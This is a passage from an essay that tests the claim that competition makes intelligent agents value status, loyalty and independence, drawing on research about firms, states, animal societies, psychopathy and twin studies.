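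According to *The importance of status in markets* (2012), more than 160 articles have followed Podolny's work, and they show that status affects many outcomes, including how buyers judge a product's quality. Researchers can overestimate these effects, because high-status firms often make better products. But the benefits of status are probably large enough to give firms a reason to seek it.

### Trust and independence

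Firms also seem to trust partners they know. Ranjay Gulati studied alliances that companies formed between 1970 and 1989, and found that companies that had allied with each other before were less likely to insist on shared ownership, which protects each side against cheating. Managers at 11 large multinational corporations told interviewers that they used their existing alliances to learn about possible partners. These patterns resemble the reciprocity and reputation of the repeated games.

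Trust does not grow steadily, however. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, studied two large American carmakers and their suppliers, and found a period of ambivalence early in the relationship. They also considered the history between the employees who deal with the other company separately from the history between the companies. This distinction matters for Goetz's claim because if a supplier's trust disappears when a particular buyer retires, it was trust between two people rather than between two companies.

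Firms can trust each other for years without being loyal. A carmaker may trust a supplier because it knows the supplier needs the next order. The carmaker would show loyalty as a drive only if it stayed with the supplier when leaving would be more profitable, even after counting the damage leaving would do to its reputation.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) is the best-known account of how organisations seek independence. An organisation needs resources that others control, and whoever controls them can make demands. A factory with only one steel supplier, for example, has to accept that supplier's terms. To reduce this dependence, it can find a second supplier, offer the first a seat on its board, or buy the first. Pfeffer and Salancik supported this with data showing that mergers of large American companies were more common between industries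 that traded heavily with each other.

Their account answers a question from a commenter on *The UFAI among us*, who asked why corporations merge if they value independence. A firm that buys its supplier becomes more independent, but the supplier gives up its independence, often because its owners like the price. The economist Oliver Williamson explained such purchases differently, as a way to avoid the trouble of negotiating and enforcing contracts. A firm might therefore buy its supplier without caring about independence.

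Firms behave broadly as Goetz described, but profit could explain each case. Their behaviour is good evidence for the weakest version of the claim, but much poorer evidence that firms have drives.

### No compassion and no boredom

The same commenter pointed out that corporations seem to lack compassion for one another. The commenter had never seen one corporation give money to another without expecting to gain from it, and thought corporations' kindness to humans probably came from the individuals in charge or from a wish to look good.

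One reply accepted the point and suggested that kin selection cannot work for corporations. Corporations copy ideas from unrelated firms, so helping a relative does little to spread a firm's own characteristics. They can also keep growing instead of reproducing, so a firm can seldom do more for its offspring than for itself, as some animals can. Another commenter disagreed, and compared a company that supports a business it has spun off to a strawberry plant feeding its offshoots. But the parent company or its shareholders usually own shares in the new business, so the support may just be a good investment.

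Most corporations do not seem to get bored either, and the commenter attributed the apparent exceptions to bored executives or customers. A drinks company can sell the same drink for a century if people keep buying it. Firms spend money on research to find better products. Yudkowsky expected a successful mind without boredom to behave this way.

These are a few people's impressions, but they fit the strongest version of Goetz's claim less well than the view that competition favours power and resources. If competition and intelligence were enough to produce compassion, corporations should themselves be compassionate.

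### Organisations are made of people

Even the values that corporations do seem to have may come from people. If so, replacing the people in charge might change how a firm behaves. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for such changes by following just over 500 top managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least two of the firms, for three years or more at each.

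They first measured how much of the variation in each policy they could explain by the firm, the year and changing conditions such as the firm's size and earnings. Then they added the managers' identities. For example, if a manager's firms both made unusually many acquisitions while that manager was there, the manager's identity would help explain how many they made.

| Policy or result | Variation explained without managers | With managers |
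|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Earnings relative to interest payments | 31% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |

(The percentages allow for the number of factors in each model.)

Managers with an MBA also tended to follow more aggressive strategies, while chief executives from older generations tended to be more cautious. Bertrand and Schoar warned that firms do not choose managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies, who then carries out the board's decision.

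Much of the apparent influence of managers may be a statistical artefact. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial "style"* and generally found weaker effects. When they randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, the results were about as strong as with the real data. One likely reason is that a firm's policies change slowly, so almost any stretch of several years differs from the firm's long-run average, whoever is in charge.

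Chief executives' deaths and illnesses offer a better test, because boards do not choose when they happen. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), a study of 8,615 American firms between 1990 and 2007, found no significant unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after chief executives left for these reasons. The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), did find unusually large changes after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. It concluded that managers may well have an effect, but one that the board anticipates when it hires them.

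Other researchers still find that individuals matter. Quigley and Graffin (2017) attribute about 22% of the variation in firms' performance to the chief executive. Their method gave only 0.1% when they replaced performance with random numbers. This is reassuring, but a real firm's results drift over time, and random numbers need not. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers who change firms also affect each firm's exposure to market-wide risk.

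But none of these studies can rule out human influence, because they measure only the differences between managers. Suppose every chief executive would give up 5% of profits to lead a more admired company. Replacing one with another would not change that trade-off, so even a perfect study would find that individual managers had no effect on it. Yet the company's pursuit of status would come entirely from its executives. To find out what humans contribute to a firm, we would have to replace them with something other than humans.

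People also shape a corporation by setting its purpose and legal duties. In the discussion of blogospheroid's *Imperfect Levers* (2010), another LessWrong post, one commenter argued that the law obliges for-profit corporations to put making money first. Another added that they must do so within the law, and a third replied that in practice corporations will break the law when the profit exceeds the likely fines. If the first commenter is even partly right, people designed corporations to pursue money, and competition did not need to produce that goal.

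A commenter on Goetz's post suggested looking at bureaucracies instead, citing the "Iron Law of Bureaucracy". This is the idea that people devoted to an organisation itself end up controlling it, at the expense of those devoted to its original purpose. For example, a charity might spend more and more on its own offices. Its founders did not intend this, so in a sense the charity has acquired a goal of its own. But its staff's desire to keep their jobs could explain the new goal without any competition between charities.

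### Why firms resemble one another

If competition shapes organisations, it presumably removes those that perform badly or forces the rest to adapt. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman emphasised removal. They argued that strong pressures keep organisations from changing their basic structure, so populations of organisations change mainly because some kinds survive and others fail. A typewriter company, for example, might be more likely to go out of business than to become a computer company. Later researchers came to regard changes within existing organisations as no less important than foundings and failures.

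DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), offered a very different explanation for why organisations are alike. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic. They described three processes:

- Organisations become alike under pressure from the law and from others they depend on, as when every listed company has to publish its accounts in the same form.
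- When they are unsure what to do, they copy organisations that seem successful.
- Their managers have had the same professional training and bring the same ideas to each job.

None of these requires the resulting practice to be the most efficient. If a hundred companies adopt a code of ethics because their managers attended the same business schools, the code has one origin, so counting each company as a separate case of convergence would be a mistake, like counting every mammal's eyes as a separate origin of eyes.

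The two accounts can both be true of different traits, and they make different predictions. If selection explains why firms value alliances or status, these values should be strongest where firms fail most often. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, firms should be most alike where they depend on the same source of money, have unclear goals or employ members of the same profession. Public universities should then closely resemble one another even though few ever shut down.

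Goetz's parallel between the stages of corporate and human history has a similar weakness and also fits the history badly. Not all corporations started as cutthroat competitors. The English East India Company began in 1600 with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its shareholders voted at meetings long before most English people could vote for Parliament, so voting did not arrive at the same stage in both histories. The keiretsu mostly took shape after the Second World War, when the Allied occupation of Japan had broken up older, family-controlled groups. People also made contracts, and courts enforced them, long before corporations existed, so firms did not develop contract law by themselves.

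### What states want

States are a useful second case because they compete without a government above them to enforce their agreements, whereas a firm can take a dishonest partner to court. Political scientists call this lack of a common ruler anarchy, a term that does not necessarily imply disorder.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that anarchy makes states alike. Each must protect itself because it cannot count on anyone else to do so. States that neglect their power suffer, and others learn from this and copy what works, such as a more effective way of organising an army. States with very different religions and constitutions therefore end up raising armies, watching their rivals and joining forces against whoever becomes too strong. Waltz took the idea partly from economics, where competition pushes firms towards similar behaviour whatever their owners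 are like.

This is close to Goetz's claim, but it cannot show that competition made states want to survive, because Waltz assumed that they do and worked out how they would then act. He also noted that far fewer states die than firms. Selection among states must therefore be weak, and imitation must shape them more than selection does.

Alexander Wendt replied in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy alone does not determine whether states fear one another. He imagined humans meeting an alien civilisation for the first time. We would watch what the aliens did and respond to it, rather than assume they were about to attack. Peaceful behaviour on both sides would lead each to expect peace, while threats would lead each to expect war. States have similarly learned to regard one another as friends, rivals or enemies. Wendt later observed that the United States worries more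 about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about 500 British ones.

In repeated-game terms, Waltz and Wendt disagree about how many stable outcomes anarchy allows. Wendt's argument counts against the idea that competition alone determines how states treat one another. But in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt accepted that states generally want survival, autonomy, economic well-being and collective self-esteem, which overlaps with much of Goetz's list of independence, resources and status. For Wendt, shared ideas mainly affect how states pursue these things and whether they come to care about one another.

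### Do states fight for status?

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon tested whether states go to war over status. He estimated each state's status from the network of diplomatic ties and compared it with the status its power would lead it to expect. States with less status than expected were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Their position within their own group of states mattered most, so a regional power may care more about its rank among its neighbours than about its rank in the world.

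Renshon also found that starting a conflict, and winning it, brought substantial gains in status over the next five and ten years. According to Larson's review, he argues that leaders use force strategically to change their state's image, whereas earlier researchers had attributed such conflicts to frustration. A state with a reputation for strength may get its way without fighting, so status could be an instrumental value for states, as it seems to be for banks.

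The association does not prove that low status causes wars. A rising power may have less recognition than its strength would suggest, but it may also have other reasons to fight, such as a claim to territory. H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum on international history and security, held a roundtable on Renshon's book. One reviewer there pointed to Renshon's experiments, in which people's dispositions affected whether a threat to status led them to escalate a conflict. This suggests that a state's concern for status depends partly on the people who lead it.

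### Separating competition from human influence

Human-like behaviour can persist in firms and states at a scale where no single person has planned it. But because people take part in their decisions, these cases cannot show whether such behaviour would arise without people. To tell whether competition or human involvement explains it, we would have to vary how strong the competition is and how much humans take part in decisions.

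| | People make the decisions | Programs decide, without learning values from people |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong competition** | Both explanations predict loyalty and status-seeking | Only Goetz's claim predicts them |
| **Little competition** | Only human influence predicts them | Neither predicts them |

Nearly all the studies of firms and states belong in the top left, where the two explanations make the same prediction. Protected monopolies are closer to the bottom left. If their managers cared as much about status as managers in competitive industries do, this would suggest that people had brought the concern with them. But it would be weak evidence against Goetz, because a monopoly's departments still compete for budgets and its managers still compete for promotion.

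The top-right case would be the most informative. One commenter on Goetz's post suggested comparing a company that is 90% human and 10% machine with one that has the opposite proportions. Another asked whether a company with about 300 people and 2,500 computers was already 90% machine. It doesn't count as 90% machine for this purpose if the people still decide whom to trust and what to buy. Some firms already use programs that set prices without a human deciding each one, but people still give those programs the goal of making money. A full test would need programs that could also choose and abandon allies and build a reputation, without having learned from human writing how people do these things.

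## Evidence from animals and from differences between brains

Animals compete and form alliances without human direction, so human influence cannot explain any resemblance between their values and ours. Researchers can also compare distantly related species that face similar social problems, and different brains in nearly the same surroundings.

### Pecking orders

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which of his hens pecked which when he was ten, and in 1922 he published the first description of a pecking order, which biologists now call a dominance hierarchy. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nearly all animal societies have some kind of hierarchy. *DomArchive* (Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues, 2022) collected 436 sets of dominance records covering 135 species and more than 243,000 encounters.

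The hierarchies are also alike in structure. Suppose hen A dominates B and B dominates C. The ranking is consistent if A also dominates C, but circular if C dominates A. If a coin toss decided each pair, two of the eight equally likely results would be circular, so a quarter of all trios would have no consistent ranking.

Shizuka and McDonald (2015), in *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, looked for such circles in 172 groups of animals, including primates, elephants, birds, fish and social insects. For each group, they made 1,000 random versions by keeping the record of which animals had met and choosing the winners at random. Consistent trios were more common in the real group than in the random versions in 97% of cases, and circles were rarer in 99%. Neither the type of animal nor captivity made a detectable difference. The one clear exception was a group of captive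 female gorillas, which had more circles than expected.

Shizuka and McDonald found much of their data by searching for the phrase "dominance hierarchy", so they may have missed societies without one. Published data can also make strict rankings seem rarer than they are. A study of 31 flocks of willow tits found a strict ranking in over 90% of them, but reported the data only for the exceptions.

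A more serious problem is that a consistent ranking is weak evidence of what the animals want. *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* (2023) describes a simulation in which equally strong competitors form complex hierarchies only because the result of one contest affects their chances in the next. Genes don't seek status, yet the paper also points out that consistent trios are unusually common, and circles unusually rare, in the networks by which genes regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*.

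Animals usually gain from high rank, often by having more offspring, so selection can favour a desire for it. But they get rank in very different ways. Male elephant seals rely largely on size, while female spotted hyenas tend to inherit their mother's rank. Species also differ in how they treat those below them. Female rhesus macaques demand strict submission and rarely make up after a conflict. Among female Tonkean macaques, those attacked often fight back, and opponents frequently make up.

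These differences depend partly on how closely species are related. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) analysed 156 sets of records from 38 primate species. Closely related species were no more alike than other species in how consistently females could be ranked, but they tended to have similar steepness, which is how sharply success in contests falls with rank. Whether a ranking exists therefore seems to depend little on lineage, while how steep it is may depend on lineage more. This contrast is tentative because both measures also fall when researchers have seen fewer of the possible pairs interact.

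### Alliances among dolphins

Alliances are better evidence for Goetz's claim, because animals have to choose their partners and keep them. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, two or three male bottlenose dolphins herd a female together and keep her with them for hours to weeks. Nearly every adult male also belongs to a larger alliance of 4 to 14 males, who help one another take females from rivals and defend the females they have. Some of these larger alliances also cooperate with each other.

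Connor, Krützen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, studied 121 of these males using observations from 2001 to 2006. Males with stronger bonds inside their own alliance spent more time with females and kept individual females for longer. Males with stronger bonds to other alliances also kept females for longer, but did not spend more of their days with females. The number of allies a male had made no clear difference.

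The allies are mostly unrelated males of about the same age, so kin selection is unlikely to explain their cooperation. Alliances can last for decades, and few adults switch. When researchers played recordings of individual dolphins' identifying whistles, males treated members of their own alliance as a team, whether or not they had a close bond with the male they heard. This looks like loyalty to a group, and it fits the earlier example in which Ann, Bea and Cal gained by keeping reliable allies. It has the same drawback for outsiders, who here include the females that the males herd.

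The study shows a correlation, which might arise because strong or healthy males attract both allies and females. Still, Connor and colleagues have good reason to call the alliances a case of convergence with humans, since the two species have very different bodies and habitats.

The environment seems to matter among dolphins too. *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat* (Connor, Cioffi and colleagues, 2017) reports that male bottlenose dolphins form no alliances in some populations and only pairs in others. This suggests that a dolphin brain alone is not enough to produce alliances. The populations differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which condition is responsible.

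### Food sharing among vampire bats

Vampire bats live on blood and can starve after two or three nights without a meal. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for one that has not. Reciprocity should be advantageous in roughly this situation, because the meal may save the receiver's life at a fairly small loss to the giver.

Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) studied how such relationships begin in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*. They caught 27 adult female vampire bats at two sites far apart in Panama and introduced them to one another. Over 15 months, they ran 638 trials in which they kept a bat from feeding and then watched which bats groomed and fed it. Among these females, new grooming relationships formed in 78% of the possible cases, but new food-sharing relationships formed in only 16%.

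The bats seemed to test a relationship before giving away blood. They groomed future donors increasingly often until the first donation, after which the rate levelled off. Their grooming of bats that never became donors increased less. In 13 pairs of former strangers, each bat fed the other, whereas 4.6 such pairs were expected by chance. Bats also formed new relationships faster when no old companions were available. The researchers found no sign that the bats favoured relatives when forming new relationships with bats born in captivity.

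This is a form of reciprocity in which partners begin with small favours and move on to larger ones. To prove it, researchers would have to stop one bat from returning favours and see whether its partner then gave less, which Carter and colleagues did not do. A later analysis of the same introductions, *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024), found that the bats' first hours together poorly predicted which of them would become long-term partners. That doesn't count against reciprocity, but it suggests that bats do not choose long-term partners at their first meeting.

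Living in groups is not enough to produce close bonds in bats. *Social Grooming in Bats* (2015) compared vampire bats with four other group-living species, all in captivity, and found that the vampire bats spent about 14 times as long grooming one another. Their need for help with food could explain this, though the species also differ in other ways.

### Insects that cooperate without friends

Animals can cooperate closely without individual bonds. Ants and bees cooperate more closely than dolphins or vampire bats, which do form such bonds. Most ant and bee workers never reproduce, and many die defending the nest. Some paper wasps recognise one another's faces, but in a large ant colony a worker generally treats another as a nestmate because it has the right smell. The caterpillars of certain blue butterflies get the ants' help by imitating that smell. Ants carry them home and feed them,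 sometimes while the caterpillars eat the ants' own young.

The main reason for this cooperation is kinship, which can also lead to strict policing. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. By the usual measure, she shares half of her genes with her own son and a quarter with the queen's son, who is her brother. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with, and averages 1/8 + 1/(4*n*) if *n* males each fathered an equal share of the workers.

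If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, so she should prefer them to her brothers. With ten mates it is only 0.15, and she does better if her sisters lay no eggs and the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. Each worker would gain from having sons of her own, but other workers remove most of the eggs that workers lay, as the biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989.

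In Millidge's terms, this defence against cheats serves the same purpose as righteous anger, but there is no sign that the bees are angry with the cheats or fond of the others. The defence suits a society of sisters with one mother, as do the murderous duties that Darwin imagined for intelligent hive-bees. The insects therefore support the argument that competition favours cooperation, but they also suggest that cooperation does not require friendship.

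Ants do not refute Goetz's claim, which applies only above a certain level of intelligence. Ants differ from dolphins both in their brains and in how closely group members are related, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether ants lack friendship because their nervous systems are different or because close kinship makes friendship unnecessary.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are a better comparison for finding out why social lives differ, because their lineages separated only about two million years ago. Male chimpanzees form coalitions, dominate females and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Female bonobos often band together against males and can outrank them, and neighbouring bonobo groups usually tolerate each other.

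The most common explanation is that bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is more plentiful and evenly spread and there are no gorillas to compete for it. This lets females stay together and support one another. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, they could then choose less aggressive mates, and selection made bonobos gentler. If so, two species with almost the same ancestry came to have different values because they faced different kinds of competition.

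Recent observations complicate this story. For *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania from morning to night. The bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive encounters as the chimpanzees, and three times as many that involved physical contact, according to Science Friday. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more often.

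Other comparisons have given different results. The figures in the table come from *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026), which includes the comparison in zoos.

| Where | Bonobos | Chimpanzees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolopori and Gombe | 12 males | 15 males | Male bonobos more aggressive |
| Wamba and Kalinzu | 11 males | 10 males | Male chimpanzees had more physical aggression |
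| European zoos | 88 of both sexes | 101 of both sexes | No overall difference between species |

The wild results come from so few males in so few groups that either could easily reflect the particular groups studied. In the zoos, aggression varied greatly between groups of the same species, and CNA's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* (2026) reports that the most and least aggressive groups were both bonobos.

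Attacks can also be frequent without being severe. Maud Mouginot told The New York Times (2024) that male bonobos may fight more because fighting is less risky for them. Male chimpanzees form coalitions, so one who attacks a rival may have to face several. The anthropologist Brian Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication hypothesis, accepted that it needed refinement but replied, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." In 2025, researchers reported one killing within a bonobo group, though such killings still seem much rarer among bonobos than among chimpanzees.

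These findings are evidence against describing either species as having a single value such as peacefulness. They fit the theory of alliances fairly well, because coalitions can make fights rarer but more dangerous.

The most useful finding for the dispute about hardware comes from the zoos. Keepers feed both bonobos and chimpanzees, so the animals no longer face the different food supplies of their wild ancestors. Yet female bonobos were more aggressive towards males than female chimpanzees were, and male chimpanzees directed relatively more of their aggression at females than male bonobos did. If the difference is inherited, past competition has left the two species with different tendencies that remain when the competition changes. But groups may also pass on customs by learning, so the zoo study is not enough to determine how much of the difference is innate.

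### Voles that bond and voles that do not

Prairie voles and montane voles, two North American species, give a sharper comparison because they look much the same and live in similar cages in the laboratory. Prairie voles form pair bonds. They prefer to sit with their mate, attack strangers and become distressed when separated. Montane voles mate with many partners and do not usually form such bonds. Their present surroundings cannot explain this difference, although their ancestors' surroundings may explain why their brains differ.

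One difference is in how the brain responds to oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals between brain cells. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in brain areas involved in reward (*Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, 2026). Researchers usually measure a bond by tethering the partner and a stranger at opposite ends of a cage and recording which one the vole sits beside. Infusing oxytocin into a female's brain makes her prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocks the receptor prevents this.

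*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and that both males and females still formed pair bonds. This challenged the long-held view that a single molecule produces the voles' attachment. A vole that grows up without the receptor may develop another way to bond, whereas a drug that blocks the receptor suddenly disables a system the adult brain already relies on.

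The oxytocin receptor still affects social behaviour. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding and fidelity in the nucleus accumbens* (2026) reports that females without it were less friendly towards unfamiliar males, and males without it took more interest in unfamiliar females. Losing the receptor also changed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area. But females grew more affectionate towards their partners over time with or without the receptor.

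An experiment on a third species, the promiscuous meadow vole, shows more directly that changing the brain can change attachment. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add extra receptors for vasopressin, a hormone related to oxytocin, to a reward area in males. These males became much more likely to prefer a partner to a stranger. The experiment did not change the voles' environment, and there is no reason to think it made them more intelligent.

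Together, the vole studies suggest that a brain needs some mechanism for attachment, but that no single part of the prairie vole's usual mechanism is essential. These findings fit Byrnes's view that social values depend on innate drives. They are also compatible with Goetz's view, because if several mechanisms can produce the same bond, selection may produce one of them in many kinds of brain.

### Intelligent people without normal concern

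Psychopathy raises the same question about humans. It is a lasting lack of remorse and concern for others, usually with shallow emotions, deceit and impulsive behaviour. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described many such people in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) and listed good intelligence among their typical features. Later studies have generally found at most a weak link between psychopathy and intelligence. Estimates of how common it is depend on the cutoff researchers use, but a typical figure is about 1% of adults.

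Many people with psychopathic traits understand well what others feel. Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) showed videos of hands touching, sometimes painfully or affectionately, to male offenders with psychopathy and to other men. At first, brain areas that are active when a person experiences such touch themselves responded less in the offenders than in the other men. When the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared.

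This suggests that the offenders could imagine another person's feelings but did not do so by default. That makes it harder to argue that empathy follows automatically from the ability to model other people. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that a ruthless ape could use the same ability only to predict its rivals.

Genes seem to contribute a good deal to psychopathic traits. Viding and colleagues (2005) studied about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales whose teachers had rated them for callousness. Genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the most callous children and the average. Childhood circumstances still matter, and some adults with psychopathic traits suffered severe abuse, so comparing people with and without these traits doesn't hold the environment perfectly fixed. But psychopathy shows that ordinary intelligence and life in a human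 society are not enough to give every person normal concern for others.

Many people with psychopathy still pursue money, control and status, which we would expect from the argument for instrumental convergence. Proneness to boredom is also one of the 20 items on the checklist that psychologists most often use to diagnose psychopathy. Yudkowsky named boredom and sympathy together among the most important human qualities, but even within a single species, an individual can be easily bored and have little sympathy.

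Defenders of Goetz can reply that competition may keep psychopathy going. The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that cheats do well while they are rare and less well as others become wary of them. The same reasoning gave a stable mixture of 75% helpers and 25% cheats in the earlier game. If Mealey is right, competition predictably produces a small number of callous people. Psychopathy may instead be harmful on balance, with new mutations continually replacing the genes that selection removes. It is not yet clear from the evidence which explanation is right.

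### Twins and the strength of values

Psychopathy is an extreme case, but ordinary people also differ in how much they value things, and twin studies can estimate how much of that variation is due to genetic differences. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Suppose the correlation between twins in how much they value status is 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 40%, so genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in how much people in that population value status.

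Studies of twins raised apart can help test that assumption. Keller, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) gave 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs of these twins a questionnaire about what they wanted from work. It covered achievement, comfort, status, altruism, safety and autonomy, which overlap with some of the values on Goetz's list. On average, genetic differences accounted for about 40% of the variation in their answers. This estimate is rough because there were so few pairs, but it is not unusual. Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015) combined fifty years of twin research on 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 49%.

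Heritability, however, measures only how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. The number of legs has a heritability close to zero, even though genes are the reason we have legs, because almost everyone is born with two and those with fewer have usually lost one in an accident. Similarly, if everyone had exactly the same innate wish for approval, its heritability would be zero. A heritability of 40% for status therefore helps explain why some people care about it more than others, but it doesn't explain why people care about it at all.

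Twin studies therefore count against the idea that competition and intelligence determine how strongly each agent holds each value. They provide very little evidence about whether an agent with no human genes would come to value status.

### Shared ancestry

Dolphins, bats, primates and birds are not four independent confirmations of Goetz's claim. All vertebrates inherited much of their brain machinery from common ancestors, including a hypothalamus, reward systems that use dopamine, and chemical relatives of oxytocin and vasopressin. Humans, dolphins and bats also share an ancestor that lived perhaps 90 million years ago and nursed its young. Its brain must already have had some way to make a mother care for her offspring, and later species may have adapted that mechanism to bonds with friends and mates.

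Evidence from bonobos is consistent with such reuse. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) reports that wild female bonobos have more oxytocin in their urine after sexual contact with other females, and that those who have more of these contacts are more likely to join coalitions. Oxytocin, which helps mammals give birth and produce milk, therefore seems to play a part in coalitions too.

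Shared brain machinery cannot fully explain these behaviours, because most mammals have it but few form alliances like those in Shark Bay. Even other bottlenose dolphins don't form them, and most bats don't share blood or any other food in a similar way. The best explanation is that selection built on inherited drives, turning them into alliances or food sharing where particular social problems favoured it. This is good evidence that competition can produce similar behaviour, and even similar lasting drives, in separate lineages, as long as they start with similar brains.

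It is much weaker evidence about agents that start with nothing of the kind. Insects are a more independent test, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably had only a simple nervous system. Social insects have hierarchies, policing and loyalty to the nest, but apparently little that resembles friendship. However, their close kinship makes them a poor model for unrelated competitors. Octopuses also evolved large brains separately from ours, but most of them live alone, so they tell us little about social values. No known animal combines high intelligence, a social life among unrelated rivals and a brain that evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

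## What the level of intelligence changes

Goetz's claim covers only agents with "a particular level of intelligence". If this is a minimum, the claim's scope depends on how capable an agent must be to benefit from reciprocity or loyalty. There might also be a maximum, though Goetz did not expect one. In *The UFAI among us*, Goetz expected the ethics of corporations to be more complex than ours, and too complex for us to perceive. Millidge, however, thought that agents with enough computing power might have no moral rules at all.

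### The demands of reciprocity

Jeffrey Stevens and Marc Hauser argued in *Why be nice?* (2004) that biologists had found so few clear cases of reciprocity among animals, even though the theory makes it look easy, because many animals lack the abilities it requires. An animal has to recognise individuals, remember what each of them did, judge whether the favours roughly balance, and pass up a small gain now for a larger one later.

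Waiting may be the hardest part of exchanging favours, because a favour may take days to be returned. In a later experiment, Stevens and colleagues let monkeys choose between two food pellets immediately and six after a delay. On average, cotton-top tamarins would wait only about eight seconds for the six pellets, and common marmosets about 14.

The effects of these demands multiply. By the earlier rule for direct reciprocity, Ann gains from helping Bea when *p*, the chance that they meet again, is greater than *c*/*b*. If Bea remembers the favour only with probability *m*, and a reward keeps only a fraction *d* of its value for Ann if she has to wait, then *p* × *m* × *d* must be greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is three times *c*, the product must exceed one third. With a 90% chance of meeting again, a 60% chance of remembering and a reward that keeps 60% of its value, the product is only 0.324,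 so Ann does better by not helping.

Experiments with blue jays fit this account. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) had jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. The birds cooperated steadily only when their partner reciprocated and the food piled up in a clear box for several rounds before they could eat it, which made defecting less tempting.

Yet vampire bats share blood in a way that looks like reciprocity, so the minimum intelligence for it cannot be very high. Some animals may also cooperate this way without keeping track of favours. Rutte and Taborsky (2007) found that rats helped by strangers were more likely to help another stranger, which doesn't require recognising individuals. A monkey that grows fonder of whoever grooms it also doesn't need to count favours.

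The minimum intelligence needed for cooperation depends on an agent's built-in drives. An agent without affection needs better memory and more foresight to keep up the same cooperation. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that friendly feelings served our ancestors as a substitute for reasoning. This dependence also makes intelligence and hardware harder to separate than Goetz's claim implies.

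### Did social life produce intelligence?

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups, where an animal has to keep track of its allies, its rivals and their dealings with one another. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar supported the hypothesis in the 1990s by showing that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. If the hypothesis is right, it supports Kershenbaum's view of intelligent aliens.

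In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Fruit-eaters have to remember where and when trees ripen, but fruit also provides more energy, so diet may explain how primates could fuel large brains rather than why they needed them.

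Group size is also a crude measure of social difficulty, because a small group with shifting alliances may demand more of its members than a large herd of near-strangers. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017) found that results of this kind vary with the data set. The social brain hypothesis may still be partly right, but intelligence is not good evidence that a species has a history of reciprocity.

Octopuses show that intelligence can evolve without much social life. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can learn to open a jar to get at a crab. Most octopuses live alone, never know their parents and die within a year or two. They compete for food and dens, and sometimes eat one another, but show nothing like loyalty or lasting alliances. Goetz's claim can still hold, but only if "a competitive environment" includes repeated dealings with others who can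 help or harm.

Even octopuses sometimes hunt with partners. Sampaio and colleagues (2020) filmed octopuses in the Red Sea occasionally punching the fish they were hunting with. Some punches drove a fish away from food, but others brought the octopus no visible benefit. The researchers suggested that these might be spite or punishment for an uncooperative partner.

### Higher and lower scorers in the same game

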